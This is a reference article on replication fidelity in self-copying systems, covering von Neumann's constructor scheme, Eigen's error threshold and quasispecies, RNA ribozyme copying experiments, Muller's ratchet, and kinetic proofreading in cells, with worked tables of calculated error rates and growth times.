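# Replication Fidelity, Error Accumulation and Quality Control in Self-Copying Systems

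## What is copied and what does the copying

A self-copying system makes more systems of its own kind, each able to do the same. Every living cell is one. Engineers have worked on designs for self-copying machines since the 1940s, largely because a stock of them would multiply as bacteria do in fresh broth. But no copying process is perfect, and a system that copies itself also copies some of its mistakes. Replication fidelity means how closely a copy matches its original. When fidelity is too low, a line of copies eventually stops working, and keeping it high takes time and material.

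Most of the evidence comes from cells, because machines have so far copied themselves only in a weak sense. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, gives a rough measure of the difference by dividing the complexity of the whole system by the complexity of the parts that go into it. The ratio might be in the millions for a bacterium, which feeds on small molecules, but only tens or hundreds for the self-copying robots that existed when he wrote, which assemble a few modules that already contain motors and microprocessors. Claims about errors over many generations of self-copying machines are therefore partly inferred from cells or ordinary machine tools.

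A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting edge, and a machinist can use one to cut many of the parts of a second lathe. An automatic workshop might have one lathe, a robot arm that fits parts together, a photocopier, and a drawing that gives every dimension of the equipment. The drawing is the workshop's instructions, the stored description from which a copy is built. The lathe and arm are the builder, the machinery that carries out the instructions. In a cell, the genome holds the instructions, and enzymes and ribosomes (the molecular machines that assemble proteins) do the building.

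### A description and a constructor

In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann explained why it is not obvious that a machine can make another as complicated as itself, and then answered the difficulty. The first machine must in some way contain a complete description of the second, as well as the equipment for carrying out that description. This seems to imply that offspring must be less complicated than their parents, but organisms reproduce with no such loss, so something in the argument had to be wrong.

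His answer starts with a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of elementary parts float in large numbers. A constructor, which he labelled A, builds from these parts whatever machine an instruction describes. A copier, B, duplicates any instruction it receives. A controller, C, has A build the machine described, then has B copy the instruction, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it. If the instruction describes A, B and C themselves, they build a second assembly and give it a copy of the instruction, so the second assembly can repeat the process. In the workshop, the lathe and arm are the constructor, the photocopier is the copier, and the controller can be little more than a timer.

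The drawing has to show the lathe, the arm, the photocopier and the timer, but not itself. If it had to show itself, it would need to contain a picture of the drawing, which would contain a smaller picture, and so on without end. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's history of self-reproducing machines, attributes the escape from this regress to using the instructions twice, once when the constructor interprets them and once when the copier copies them without interpretation. A photocopier can duplicate a drawing of any machine because it treats the drawing as marks on paper. A drawing is also easier to copy than the machine itself, because it lies still on the glass, whereas a running lathe has to be stopped, and probably taken apart, before anyone can measure all of it.

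In the 1990s, Umberto Pesavento simulated a working version of the scheme, described in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*. He gave a universal constructor its own description and the ability to copy that description.

Von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene five years before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner later described the arrangement in the same terms in an interview for the archive Web of Stories. *Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) simulates a replicator with separate copying and building machines, and matches the constructor to ribosomes and the copier to RNA polymerase, the enzyme that transcribes genes into RNA. DNA polymerase is the better match for questions of inheritance, because it duplicates the genome before a cell divides. An error by RNA polymerase affects only a working copy that the cell will soon discard,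 while an error by DNA polymerase changes the genome itself.

### Three routes for error

When the instructions are separate from the builder, different kinds of errors are inherited in different ways. An error can be in the instructions, in the builder, or in dimensions that a new machine copies directly from its parent's body.

Suppose the photocopier blurs a figure, so that a 50-millimetre bearing becomes a 56-millimetre one in the copied drawing. In von Neumann's order of events, the constructor has already built the new lathe from the parent's correct drawing, so the lathe is sound but carries the faulty copy. The wrong bearing first appears in that lathe's offspring, and then in every later descendant, because the photocopier reproduces a 56 as faithfully as a 50. Von Neumann observed that changes to the instructions behave like mutations. They are usually lethal, but some allow the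 line to continue in altered form. He also let the instructions describe a by-product alongside the machine. If the workshop's drawings include a candlestick, an error in that part does not stop the lathes from multiplying, but every descendant that inherits it will make the wrong candlestick. How many such errors selection can remove depends on the length of the instructions and the error rate.

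A builder fault is different because the drawing is still right. If a slip in assembly dents a new lathe's cover, the lathe's offspring will still have smooth covers, as the drawing shows. But if the slip leaves the spindle loose in its bearing, the work wobbles and the parts come out slightly oval. Those parts include the bearing seats of the next lathe, whose spindle may also run loose. A builder fault is passed on only if it impairs how the next machine is built. Its effect may shrink at each step until it disappears, or it may grow, with faulty builders making still faultier builders until the line collapses in an error catastrophe. Ribosomes contain proteins that other ribosomes made, so the same could happen in cells.

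A fault in the builder can also introduce errors into the instructions. If the badly made part belongs to the photocopier, the workshop will produce blurred drawings, and repairing the photocopier later will not restore them.

The remaining route for errors bypasses the drawing. A lathe moves its cutting tool along the work by turning a long threaded rod, the leadscrew. The drawing may specify a new leadscrew that advances the tool 4 millimetres per turn, but the old leadscrew controls how far the tool moves while cutting the new one. If the old one advances the tool 4.001 millimetres per turn, so will the new one, plus or minus any error the cutting adds, even though the drawing is correct, the workmanship is sound and the parent runs smoothly. Chirikjian gives the example of a mould that makes a casting, which is then used to make the next mould, so that random flaws accumulate at every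 step. Only a comparison with something outside the line of copies, such as a measuring standard, can reveal how far the dimension has drifted.

Von Neumann's scheme excludes errors of this last kind because its parts float ready-made in the reservoir and fit one another by definition. Lano's simulation makes the same simplification, with blocks that are exact unit cubes on a whole-number grid and joints that never break. Models like these can show whether self-copying is logically possible, and they represent instructions well, but they are a poor guide to a workshop that must cut its own parts from raw metal, where dimensions can drift from one machine to the next.

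### How to measure an error

Engineers and biologists usually give fidelity as errors per unit copied, such as per figure on a drawing or per letter of a genome. At a fixed error rate per unit, a longer original is less likely to be copied perfectly. If a photocopier spoils one figure in 10,000, and spoils them independently, a drawing with 1,000 figures comes out perfect about 90 per cent of the time, and a drawing with 20,000 figures about 14 per cent of the time. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) name the error rate as perhaps the most significant limit on enlarging their design for a molecular assembler, a machine that would build with molecules, because an error-free copying cycle becomes too much to expect as the assembler grows.

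A copy need not be perfect to work. Tolerance is the largest departure from a specified dimension at which a part still works. Von Neumann described an electrical machine that runs properly as long as no resistor strays more than 10 per cent from its design value. The designer needs to know only how far the resistors may stray, not what might disturb them. In a self-copying line, however, errors within tolerance can accumulate. A leadscrew that is slightly too long can pass inspection and cut good parts. The next leadscrew copied from it starts with that error, so less of the tolerance is left for new ones.

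How errors accumulate depends on whether they are random or systematic. Random errors vary unpredictably, making some results too large and others too small. A systematic error has a steady cause and shifts every result in the same direction. Von Neumann worked through the random case for a computer that performs 100 million multiplications and rounds off each answer. Because the rounding errors partly cancel, the total error is likely to be about 10,000 (the square root of 100 million) times a single error. He added that later steps often amplify earlier errors, so a careful designer allows more precision than this estimate would require. If all the errors had been in the same direction, the total would have been 100 million times a single error (this report's calculation, ignoring amplification).

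Systematic errors are therefore more dangerous than random ones in a long process. They are easier to correct, since a steady error can be measured and subtracted, but they are hard to notice. Chirikjian proposes using symmetry to check copied parts. Random flaws affect different areas differently, so a part that should be symmetrical but no longer is can be corrected towards its proper shape. This should work for scattered flaws, but it would miss a casting that shrinks evenly in all directions, because the casting stays symmetrical.

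A random error can become systematic in a line of copies. Chance may decide whether a particular leadscrew comes out long or short, but every leadscrew that descends from it shares the same error, so averaging over a thousand of them will not remove it.

All of these are copying errors, which occur when one machine makes another, whereas wear builds up with use. A lathe's sliding surfaces lose metal with every hour of cutting, whatever it is making. Von Neumann remarked that injured tissue tends to restore itself while industrial materials do so much less or not at all, though he attributed this to the state of technology and not to any principle. *From Idea to Reality* points out that his own scheme has no provision for maintenance. Wear matters for inheritance because a worn lathe builds worse lathes, so its tenth copy may be less accurate than its first. Overhauling the parent does not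 correct the copies already made.

### Generations and growth

A generation is one step from a parent to the copy it makes. Lineage depth is the number of generations between a given machine and the first one. Doubling time is how long a self-copying stock takes to double. If each lathe takes 100 days to build another, does no other work and never fails, the doubling time is 100 days.

Twenty doublings turn one such lathe into just over a million, in about five and a half years. The newest line then has a depth of 20, but the average depth is only 10, because the first lathe is still producing first-generation copies. Thirty doublings would give a billion lathes. Depth rises more slowly than the stock, but it rises with every doubling, and each generation gives errors that pass from parent to copy another chance to accumulate.

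The obvious remedy is to let only the early machines reproduce and put the rest to other work. A calculation made for this reference shows the drawback, assuming that every lathe below the permitted depth builds one more in each 100-day round, that lathes at the limit build none, and that nothing wears out.

| Greatest lineage depth permitted | Rounds to pass one million lathes | Time |
|---|---|---|
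| No limit (reaches 20) | 20 | 5.5 years |
| 10 | 21 | 5.7 years |
| 5 | 43 | 11.8 years |
| 2 | 1,414 | 387 years |
| 1 | 999,999 | about 274,000 years |

Halving the greatest depth, from 20 to 10, adds only one round. The delay increases as the stock gets larger, because sustained exponential growth requires ever deeper lines, and a stock with a fixed limit on depth eventually stops growing exponentially. With a limit of 10, reaching a billion lathes takes 40 rounds instead of 30.

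Some uses of self-copying machines require far fewer than a billion of them. Chirikjian expects that accumulated manufacturing errors would almost always make later copies work less well, but he thinks the machines could still be useful. He argues that for gathering resources in space, a line that multiplied the original equipment between 10 and 100 times (four to seven doublings) before it failed would already be a tremendous gain.

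Fast growth also keeps the stock young. With no limit on depth, half the lathes at the end of any round were made in that round, so they have little wear, but any hidden faults have had little time to show. A lathe whose defect becomes apparent only after three rounds of work already has seven descendants, and the four newest have not cut anything yet.

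## The error threshold for copied instructions

A mistake in copied instructions passes to every later copy made from them. Even a very good copier makes occasional errors, and a new error very rarely undoes an old one, so a line of copies with nothing to remove mistakes would eventually lose its instructions. Some genes have stayed recognisable for billions of years, largely because organisms with faulty copies tend to leave fewer descendants. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the error threshold, the copying error rate above which this kind of selection can no longer preserve instructions of a given length.

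### Eigen's limit on length

Eigen had in mind molecules such as RNA, a chain built from four kinds of unit called nucleotides. Suppose a sequence has L units, and the copier gets each one wrong with probability u, independently of the others. The chance of copying one unit correctly is 1 − u, so the chance of copying all of them correctly is

Q = (1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

The approximation is good when u is small. The product uL is the average number of errors per copy.

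A simplified model of selection assumes that one sequence, the master, reproduces faster than any other, and that all its mutants reproduce at the same lower rate. In the time a mutant takes to make one copy, the master makes s copies, of which a fraction Q are perfect. Apart from rare errors that restore the master, which the model ignores, mutants produce only mutants. The master therefore persists only while sQ is greater than 1. Below that value, some of its copies are still perfect, but its share of the population shrinks in every round until it disappears.

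At the threshold, sQ = 1. Substituting e^(−uL) for Q and taking logarithms gives the greatest length that selection can maintain:

L(max) ≈ ln(s) / u

If the copier gets one unit in 100 wrong and the master reproduces ten times as fast as its mutants, ln(s) is about 2.3 and the length limit is about 230 units.

The same assumptions also give the master's share of the population once the proportions settle. If masters make up a share x, the next round contains sQx masters in a total of sx + (1 − x), so the share stops changing when x = (sQ − 1)/(s − 1). The table applies this formula to the example above. The calculation was made for this reference and assumes a very large population.

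| Length in units | Copies of the master that are perfect | Master's eventual share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 56% |
| 100 | 37% | 30% |
| 150 | 22% | 13% |
| 200 | 13% | 4% |
| 229 | just over 10% | 0.01% |
| 230 or more | under 10% | none |

The master becomes a small minority well before it disappears. At 200 units, 96 per cent of the population carries at least one error, yet the correct sequence survives indefinitely. Eigen and his colleague Peter Schuster called this settled mixture of a master and its mutants a quasispecies. There is some evidence that viruses form them. In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) describe an experiment in which Burch and Chao isolated an unusually fit individual of a virus that infects bacteria and let it multiply. The fitness of its descendants declined to that of the original culture, as expected if the fit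 individual had been a rare master whose mutants then built up again.

Because s enters the formula only through its logarithm, stricter selection adds little to the maximum length. Raising the master's advantage from 10 to 100 doubles the limit, to 460 units, whereas cutting the error rate to a tenth raises it tenfold. Only 14 per cent of copies of the workshop's 20,000-figure drawing come out perfect, so workshops with perfect drawings would have to multiply more than seven times as fast as those with flawed ones to avoid being displaced.

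### A test with RNA enzymes

Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce (2024), in *RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA*, compared a less accurate copier with a more accurate one. They used each to copy the hammerhead ribozyme, an RNA enzyme that cuts other RNA. Each copier was itself a larger ribozyme, an RNA polymerase. It first made the hammerhead's complementary strand, in which each nucleotide is replaced by its partner, and then copied that strand back into a hammerhead. The researchers tied the new hammerheads to beads with a strip of RNA, collected those that cut themselves loose, multiplied them with protein enzymes and repeated the process.

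They ran eight rounds with each of two polymerases. Over the two copying steps, the older polymerase copied 81.4 per cent of nucleotides correctly and the newer one 89.1 per cent. With the older polymerase, more than half the molecules had at least five mutations by the third round, and by the eighth the population could barely cut RNA. With the newer one, the average was still below five mutations after eight rounds, and the population kept its ability to cut. Its most successful variants were three to eight times as fit as the original because the polymerase copied them much more readily, although they cut somewhat less well.

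The simplest version of the theory predicts failure in both cases. The polymerase had to copy 27 nucleotides of the hammerhead, and if selection can tolerate about one error per copy, the maximum error rate is 1/27, or 3.7 per cent. The newer polymerase's rate was 10.9 per cent. Papastavrou and colleagues explain that the line survived because strong selection raises the limit by a factor of ln(s) and because only 10 of the 27 positions tolerate no change.

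The number of positions that matter makes a large difference. A calculation for this reference treats errors as independent and asks how great an advantage working hammerheads would need over the rest:

| Copying accuracy | If all 27 positions must be right | If only the 10 strictest must be right |
|---|---|---|
| 81.4% | about 260 to 1 | about 8 to 1 |
| 89.1% | about 23 to 1 | about 3 to 1 |

The true requirement lies between the columns, since many of the other 17 positions tolerate some changes but not others. But L in Eigen's formula makes more sense as the number of units that matter than as the number copied.

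The experiment followed one line of descent per polymerase, and the two lines ran at different magnesium concentrations, which also affect accuracy. It therefore compares two copying systems and does not isolate the effect of accuracy. Still, the outcomes differed so much that chance seems an unlikely explanation.

### Eigen's paradox

A bacterium's genome can be millions of base pairs long because the cell's enzymes copy DNA with very few errors, partly by correcting mistakes as they go. Before such enzymes existed, copying was presumably so inaccurate that only short sequences could last. Eigen's paradox is that these sequences would have been too short to encode the enzymes needed to maintain longer ones.

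The error threshold is a puzzle mainly for theories of how life began. According to the RNA world hypothesis, early life used RNA both to store instructions and to catalyse reactions, so a single polymerase ribozyme might have copied itself without any proteins. It would still have had to copy accurately enough to preserve its own sequence. The newer polymerase in the hammerhead experiment is 182 nucleotides long, so under the one-error-per-copy rule its error rate could be no more than about 0.5 per cent. Papastavrou and colleagues think that an accuracy of 97 to 98 per cent, which their polymerase has not reached, would probably be enough under suitable selection because many positions tolerate changes.

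A smaller polymerase would have less to copy. In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 trillion random RNA sequences for one that could join short pieces of RNA along a template. After 18 rounds of selection and some trimming, they had QT45, which is 45 nucleotides long. It works in partly frozen, slightly alkaline water and builds RNA from ready-made groups of three nucleotides.

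QT45 made its own complementary strand from a mixture of all 64 possible triplets, with 94.1 per cent of nucleotides correct. In a separate reaction it made a copy of itself from that complementary strand, but the researchers supplied only the pieces it needed, including one six nucleotides long, so it had much less opportunity to make mistakes. Each reaction yielded about 0.2 per cent in 72 days. Nobody has yet run the two steps as a continuing cycle.

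Perfect copies made up 10.9 per cent of the complete complementary strands. If errors had occurred independently at the measured rate, only about 6.5 per cent would have been perfect (this report's calculation), so the errors probably came in clusters. Clustering helps a replicator because the same number of errors spoils fewer copies.

QT45's small size also makes it vulnerable to mutation. Gianni and colleagues measured the activity of every single-nucleotide mutant and 98 per cent of the double mutants, and found that most of the changes were harmful. In a model of a reproducing population based on these measurements, working variants made up less than 0.5 per cent of the population at QT45's present accuracy, and about 12 per cent at an accuracy of 97.4 per cent, which another polymerase ribozyme has reached. QT45 therefore makes the paradox much less severe but does not yet resolve it.

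Another proposed way around the limit is to divide the instructions among several molecules, each short enough to stay within it. In what Eigen and Schuster called a hypercycle, the molecules depend on one another in a ring, so none benefits from displacing the rest. Such groups are vulnerable to parasites, which are RNAs that the group copies but that contribute nothing to it. *Conditions Enabling the Persistence of Cooperating Synthetase, Ligase, and Mutation-Inhibitor Catalytic Polymers*, a modelling paper from 2026, summarises earlier work in which cooperating ribozymes persisted when they stayed close together, inside primitive cells or on mineral surfaces. Groups with fewer parasites could then do better than groups with more.

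The chemistry of copying may also have helped. Higgs (2026), in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, points out that when RNA copies without an enzyme, a wrong nucleotide slows the addition of the next one. Faulty copies are therefore less likely to be finished, so the finished ones contain fewer errors than the raw error rate implies, though many fragments are abandoned. Higgs also describes how instructions can be lost without any wrong nucleotides. If new strands grow by pairing with one overlapping fragment after another, a short sequence that occurs twice can send the growing strand to the wrong fragment, and more accurate pairing would not prevent this. In his group's simulations, patterns of 12 to 20 nucleotides copied stably, but a pattern of 44 that contained a hammerhead barely survived under the most favourable assumptions.

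### Losing the instructions and losing the population

In Eigen's model the population never dies out. When the master sequence disappears, its mutants replace it. Bull and colleagues argue that biologists have often confused this replacement with extinction, and they use a model with two types to show the difference. Type A leaves more offspring than type B, but a larger share of A's offspring are mutants. A's mutants become type B, and B's mutants die.

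In one of their examples, A has three offspring and B has two, and mutation spoils A's offspring twice as often as B's. When it spoils 20 per cent of A's and 10 per cent of B's, each A leaves 2.4 sound offspring and each B leaves 1.8, so A persists. The error threshold is at 50 and 25 per cent, where both leave 1.5. Beyond it, B outgrows A and A vanishes, though the population is still growing. B fails to replace itself only when mutation spoils more than half of its offspring, and then the whole population dies out.

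If all of A's mutants had died instead of becoming B, A would have had no competitor. It would have persisted until mutations killed two thirds of its offspring, and then the population would have gone extinct without crossing an error threshold.

This confusion is common in writing about antiviral drugs. Some of these drugs work by lethal mutagenesis, raising a virus's mutation rate until the virus dies out. Ribavirin does this to some RNA viruses by getting into the new viral RNA and causing mistakes the next time the virus copies its genome. Virologists often call the result an error catastrophe, meaning that the virus has crossed Eigen's threshold. Bull and colleagues consider it an extinction, because the virus can disappear without a hardier mutant taking over. They add that a dose too low to wipe out the virus might still keep it weak, though the extra mutations could also help it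 adapt.

Copying errors can drive yeast to extinction too. In *Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast*, Herr, Ogawa and colleagues (2011) weakened two of the cell's defences against copying errors to different degrees, producing strains with a wide range of mutation rates. They measured each rate by counting how often cells lost a gene whose loss lets them survive a poison. Cells with a single set of genes grew normally at moderately raised rates, but growth began to suffer at roughly one disabling mutation per ten thousand copies of a gene per division. Cells still formed colonies at about 1,000 times the normal mutation rate, but stopped when the rate rose above roughly one disabling mutation per thousand copies of a gene per division.

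Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so at the limit each division disables about six of them, and about one of the six is essential for survival. A simple calculation made for this report gives a similar limit. A yeast cell divides into two, and the population shrinks if more than half of the resulting cells acquire a lethal mutation. If lethal mutations occur at random and take effect immediately, this happens when they average more than ln(2), or about 0.7, per cell per division. This result is the extinction condition with two offspring in place of Eigen's relative advantage s.

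Herr and colleagues collected 113 independent survivors from a strain that should have been unable to grow. In 39 of them, the faulty DNA polymerase had acquired a second change. Each of these changes lowered the mutation rate, the weakest by a factor of three and the strongest to normal levels. The other 74 survivors apparently had changes in other genes. Selection had therefore acted on the polymerase as well as on the DNA it copied, because cells with a more accurate polymerase left more living descendants.

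In 2005 Bull and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated a true error threshold in an experiment, and suggested that RNA molecules evolving in a test tube offered the best chance of doing so. The hammerhead line copied by the less accurate polymerase probably comes closer to a true threshold than the yeast does. Its population could not die out, because the researchers multiplied whatever came off the beads. Some RNA strands also broke on their own, so hammerheads that could no longer cut still passed selection. These inactive molecules took over as Eigen's mutants do, and the population survived but lost its instructions.

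### How sharp the threshold is

Eigen assumed that one sequence reproduces quickly and all the others reproduce at the same slower rate. Biologists call an assignment of reproduction rates to sequences a fitness landscape, with the fast sequences as peaks. Real landscapes are more irregular than Eigen's, and how abruptly the instructions are lost depends on the landscape's shape.

Schuster explains in *Evolution on “realistic” fitness landscapes* that on Eigen's landscape the master becomes rare, the population changes abruptly and inheritance breaks down, all at the same error rate. On some other landscapes these happen at different rates. When he scattered fitness values at random around an average, to imitate what is known of real molecules, the threshold remained, but sometimes one master and its cloud suddenly replaced another at an error rate below the threshold. Some populations centred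 on a cluster of sequences, commonly four close relatives with high fitness. Mutation kept turning these sequences into one another, and the cluster held together up to the threshold.

At low error rates, the fastest replicator wins. As errors become more frequent, a slower replicator can displace it if many variants of the slower one's sequence work equally well, because most copying errors then do no harm. Theorists call this survival of the flattest, since the slower replicator sits on a broad, low peak in the fitness landscape and the faster one on a high, narrow peak. The same would apply to self-copying machines, where a simple design that tolerates errors might outlast a faster one whose every dimension is critical.

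Lethal mutants have caused more disagreement. Claus Wilke, citing a proof by Wagner and Krall, argued that no fitness landscape containing them can have an error threshold. The idea is appealing because a dead mutant cannot compete with the master. But Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, object that the proof arranges sequences in a single chain, where each can mutate only into its neighbour. A real sequence can change at any position, and at several positions at once, so it can mutate into other sequences by many routes that avoid a lethal one.

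When they scattered lethal mutants evenly among all possible sequences, the threshold disappeared only if almost every mutant was lethal. For a sequence of 1,000 sites that reproduces 10 per cent faster than its single-error mutants, their formula implies that the threshold disappears only if more than 99.8 per cent of mutants are lethal (this report's arithmetic). They also tried a landscape on which each additional error slows reproduction by the same factor. This landscape has no sharp threshold without lethal mutants, but adding a large proportion of them created one. The objection seems right for sequences that can mutate in many directions, though Wilke's point holds in the extreme case where no mutant survives.

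Machines may be close to that extreme. Von Neumann expected most changes to a machine's instructions to be lethal, and if he was right, most faulty lines would die out. The limit would then depend on how many copies a machine makes in its working life. If each workshop builds ten others before it wears out, its photocopier spoils one figure in 10,000, and any spoiled figure is fatal, the line can sustain a drawing of up to about 23,000 figures. This limit is our own calculation from Eigen's formula, with ten offspring in place of s.

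### Muller's ratchet

Chance can destroy good instructions even below the error threshold. In the table for the tenfold advantage, a sequence of 200 units settles at a share of about 4 per cent. In a population of 1,000 that is 38 masters, and at least one is almost certain to leave a perfect copy in any given round. A population of 100 has only about four masters. If each leaves one perfect copy on average, with random variation, all four fail to leave any about once in 55 rounds. This calculation, made for this report, assumes that the number of masters returns to four after every round in which some survive. In practice the number would vary from round to round, so the loss would usually come sooner.

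Once the last perfect copy is lost, there is nothing to make another from. The best remaining individuals have one error each, and chance eventually eliminates them too, so the best then have two. This process is called Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller, because it moves in only one direction. It is most dangerous when errors are only slightly harmful, because selection removes them slowly. Herr and colleagues cite earlier work in which yeast with high mutation rates eventually died out after researchers repeatedly cut the population down to a few cells.

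Exchanging parts of the instructions can reverse the ratchet. If one set of drawings has a blurred figure on its first page and a second set has one on its last page, a clerk can combine the good pages into a perfect set. Organisms do something similar when they recombine their genes. But recombination can also mix flawed pages into a perfect set, and Bull and colleagues note the surprising result that the master is sometimes lost at a lower error rate with recombination than without it.

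A growing stock of machines starts with a single workshop. If that workshop makes an error in the first drawing it passes on, half of all later workshops will descend from the one that received the faulty drawing. After 20 doublings, about half a million workshops will have the error, unless it slows their copying. The other half will still have the original drawing, so the error can be corrected if someone notices it. If the first workshop had worn out after making that one copy, no good drawing would be left.

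### Selection as quality control

Selection removes bad copies after they are made, like an inspector at the end of a production line, and leaves the copier's error rate unchanged. It needs no original for comparison, because a copy passes if it reproduces well enough. This is a great advantage in nature, where no protected original exists, but selection is a wasteful way to control quality.

On average, it takes 1/Q attempts to produce one perfect copy. With one error per 100 units, a sequence of 100 units takes 2.7 attempts, one of 200 units takes 7.5, and one of 1,000 units takes about 23,000. Checking earlier greatly reduces the amount of copying. If a copyist divides the 1,000 units into ten sections, checks each section as it is finished and redoes only the bad ones, the job takes 2.7 times the minimum amount of copying. These figures are calculations for this report, and they assume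 that the checks require no extra work and never miss an error. Selection cannot work section by section, because a whole cell or machine has to be built and fail before selection can remove it.

Selection also cannot preserve instructions that do not affect reproduction. A workshop with a spoiled candlestick drawing multiplies just as fast as one with a good drawing, so s is 1, ln(s) is zero and the greatest length that selection can preserve is zero. The same would be true of the drawings for almost everything that people would want self-copying machines to make. Errors in those drawings would accumulate as fast as the photocopier made them, unless someone inspected the products or checked the drawings against a protected original.

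## How cells proofread DNA and proteins, and what it costs

Enzymes catch most copying errors long before natural selection could act on them, often while the wrong unit is still at the end of the growing chain. Proofreading is a second check that rejects wrong units after a first selection. It uses energy, material or time, and it also rejects some correct units.

### The limit on a single selection

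An enzyme that copies DNA has to pick the right nucleotide out of a mixture of four kinds. All four collide with it at random, but the right one pairs properly with the template, so it binds more tightly and stays longer. If right and wrong molecules are equally common and the enzyme selects only once, the smallest possible ratio of wrong choices to right ones is

f₀ = e^(−Δ/kT)

Here Δ is the energy difference between the right and wrong molecules, and kT is the thermal energy, roughly the energy of random molecular motion at temperature T. A difference of 4.6 kT allows one error in 100, and 9.2 kT allows one in 10,000.

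Many of the molecules that a cell has to tell apart are too similar for differences in binding energy alone to give the accuracy it needs. According to *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing*, base-pairing energies alone would give about one error in 100 when DNA is copied. Pigolotti and Sartori (2016), in *Protocols for copying and proofreading in template-assisted polymerization*, describe a similar argument that the chemist Linus Pauling made in the 1950s. He argued that some amino acids are too alike for binding energy to explain how accurately cells make proteins. For valine and isoleucine, he expected at least a few errors in 100.

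Wrong molecules can also outnumber right ones. *Many will enter, few will win*, a theoretical paper from 2025, estimates that a ribosome relying on binding energy alone would have an error rate above 5 per cent, partly because several kinds of nearly matching molecule compete with the right one. A ribosome needs an error rate below about 0.2 per cent to make a chain of 300 amino acids correctly even half the time.

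Ehrenberg and Blomberg (1980) proved in *Thermodynamic constraints on kinetic proofreading in biosynthetic pathways* that, without an outside source of energy, a series of selection steps cannot exceed the selectivity limit of a single step.

### Using the same difference twice

John Hopfield, in *Kinetic Proofreading* (1974), and Jacques Ninio, in 1975, independently described how an enzyme can exceed the limit. It can use the same small energy difference twice if an energy-consuming step separates the two selections.

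Suppose right and wrong molecules bind to the enzyme equally often, but wrong ones fall off 1/f₀ times as fast, or 100 times as fast if f₀ is 1/100. As long as most molecules fall off before anything else happens to them, the ratio of wrong to right molecules on the enzyme is f₀, as in ordinary selection.

The enzyme then uses a fuel molecule to convert whatever it is holding into an activated form. It does this at the same rate for both kinds, so activated molecules also form in the ratio f₀. An activated molecule can become product, at rate W, or fall off, at rate l if it is right and l/f₀ if it is wrong. The chance that it becomes product is therefore W/(W + l) for a right molecule and W/(W + l/f₀) for a wrong one. Multiplying the two selections together gives the final ratio of wrong product to right:

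f = f₀ × (W + l) / (W + l/f₀)

When W is much smaller than l, the fraction is close to f₀, so f is close to f₀², and one error in 100 becomes one in 10,000. But when W is small, most of the right molecules also fall off before they become product. The table, calculated for this reference, shows the trade-off for f₀ = 1/100. The calculation assumes that the first selection works perfectly and that molecules enter the activated state only by the fuelled step.

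| Correct units discarded at the second check | Final error rate | Fuel molecules used per correct product |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in 100 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 1 in 200 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,100 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 in 9,000 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 in 9,900 | 101 |

Discarding a tenth of the correct units improves accuracy elevenfold and uses very little fuel. Raising the discarded share from 50 to 99 per cent nearly doubles accuracy but uses 50 times as much fuel.

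The fuel makes the activation step run in one direction. It does not help to identify wrong molecules, since the enzyme uses it on right and wrong alike. Without a source of energy, the reactions settle into an equilibrium where each one runs backwards as often as forwards. Molecules then enter the activated state through the exit for rejected ones, without passing the first selection. The second selection therefore adds no accuracy, and the ratio of wrong to right goes back to f₀.

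However, supplying more energy does not always improve accuracy. Wong, Amir and Gunawardena (2018) show in *Energy-speed-accuracy relation in complex networks for biological discrimination* that Hopfield's scheme can approach an error rate of f₀² but never reach it, and that making the activation step too fast can raise the error rate again. The enzyme then activates wrong molecules before they can fall off, so the first selection stops working.

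Kinetic proofreading does not depend on the details of a particular enzyme. *Kinetic Proofreading Can Enhance Specificity in a Nonenzymatic DNA Strand Displacement Network* (2024) applies it to a network of DNA strands that contains no enzymes.

### An experiment that counted the fuel

An enzyme that proofreads this way should use much more fuel for each wrong product than for each right one. Hopfield, Yamane and colleagues (1976) tested this prediction in *Direct experimental evidence for kinetic proofreading in amino acylation of tRNAIle*. They studied an enzyme from the bacterium *E. coli* that attaches the amino acid isoleucine to a transfer RNA (tRNA), the adapter molecule that carries an amino acid to the ribosome. The enzyme sometimes mistakenly attaches valine, which is smaller than isoleucine by one carbon and two hydrogen atoms.

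The researchers gave the enzyme one amino acid at a time and measured how much ATP, the cell's main fuel, it used for each loaded tRNA. Without proofreading, it should have used one ATP per tRNA with either amino acid. But the enzyme also strips amino acids from loaded tRNAs, and it strips valine so quickly that nobody had seen it load this tRNA with valine. The researchers therefore added EF-Tu, the protein that carries loaded tRNAs to the ribosome, because it binds them tightly and protects them from the enzyme.

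The enzyme used 1.5 ATP for each tRNA loaded with isoleucine and 270 for each one loaded with valine. It therefore discarded a third of the isoleucines it had activated and 269 of every 270 valines, which improved accuracy 180-fold. Earlier measurements had shown that the first selection favours isoleucine by a factor of about 100. When the two amino acids are equally common, the two steps together allow about one error in 18,000.

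The second check was stricter than the simplest theory requires. If the enzyme releases both products at the same rate, activated valine must leave by the discard route about 540 times as fast as activated isoleucine (this report's calculation). Ehrenberg and Blomberg mention evidence that enzymes of this type remove wrong amino acids at a separate site, so the second check can distinguish the amino acids by a different physical property from the first.

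High fuel use is good evidence of proofreading, but an enzyme might proofread without high fuel use. *The energy relay* (Hopfield, 1980) describes a scheme in which the energy released by adding one unit helps to check the next, so the enzyme uses no extra fuel.

### Three checks on a new strand of DNA

When a cell copies its DNA, the first check is the selection of each nucleotide. *Fidelity of DNA replication*, a 2018 review, estimates that DNA polymerases insert the wrong nucleotide about once in every 10,000 to 100,000. This is at least 100 times more accurate than base-pairing energies alone would allow. The four correct base pairings have nearly the same shape and fit the enzyme's active site, while mismatched bases fit badly and react slowly.

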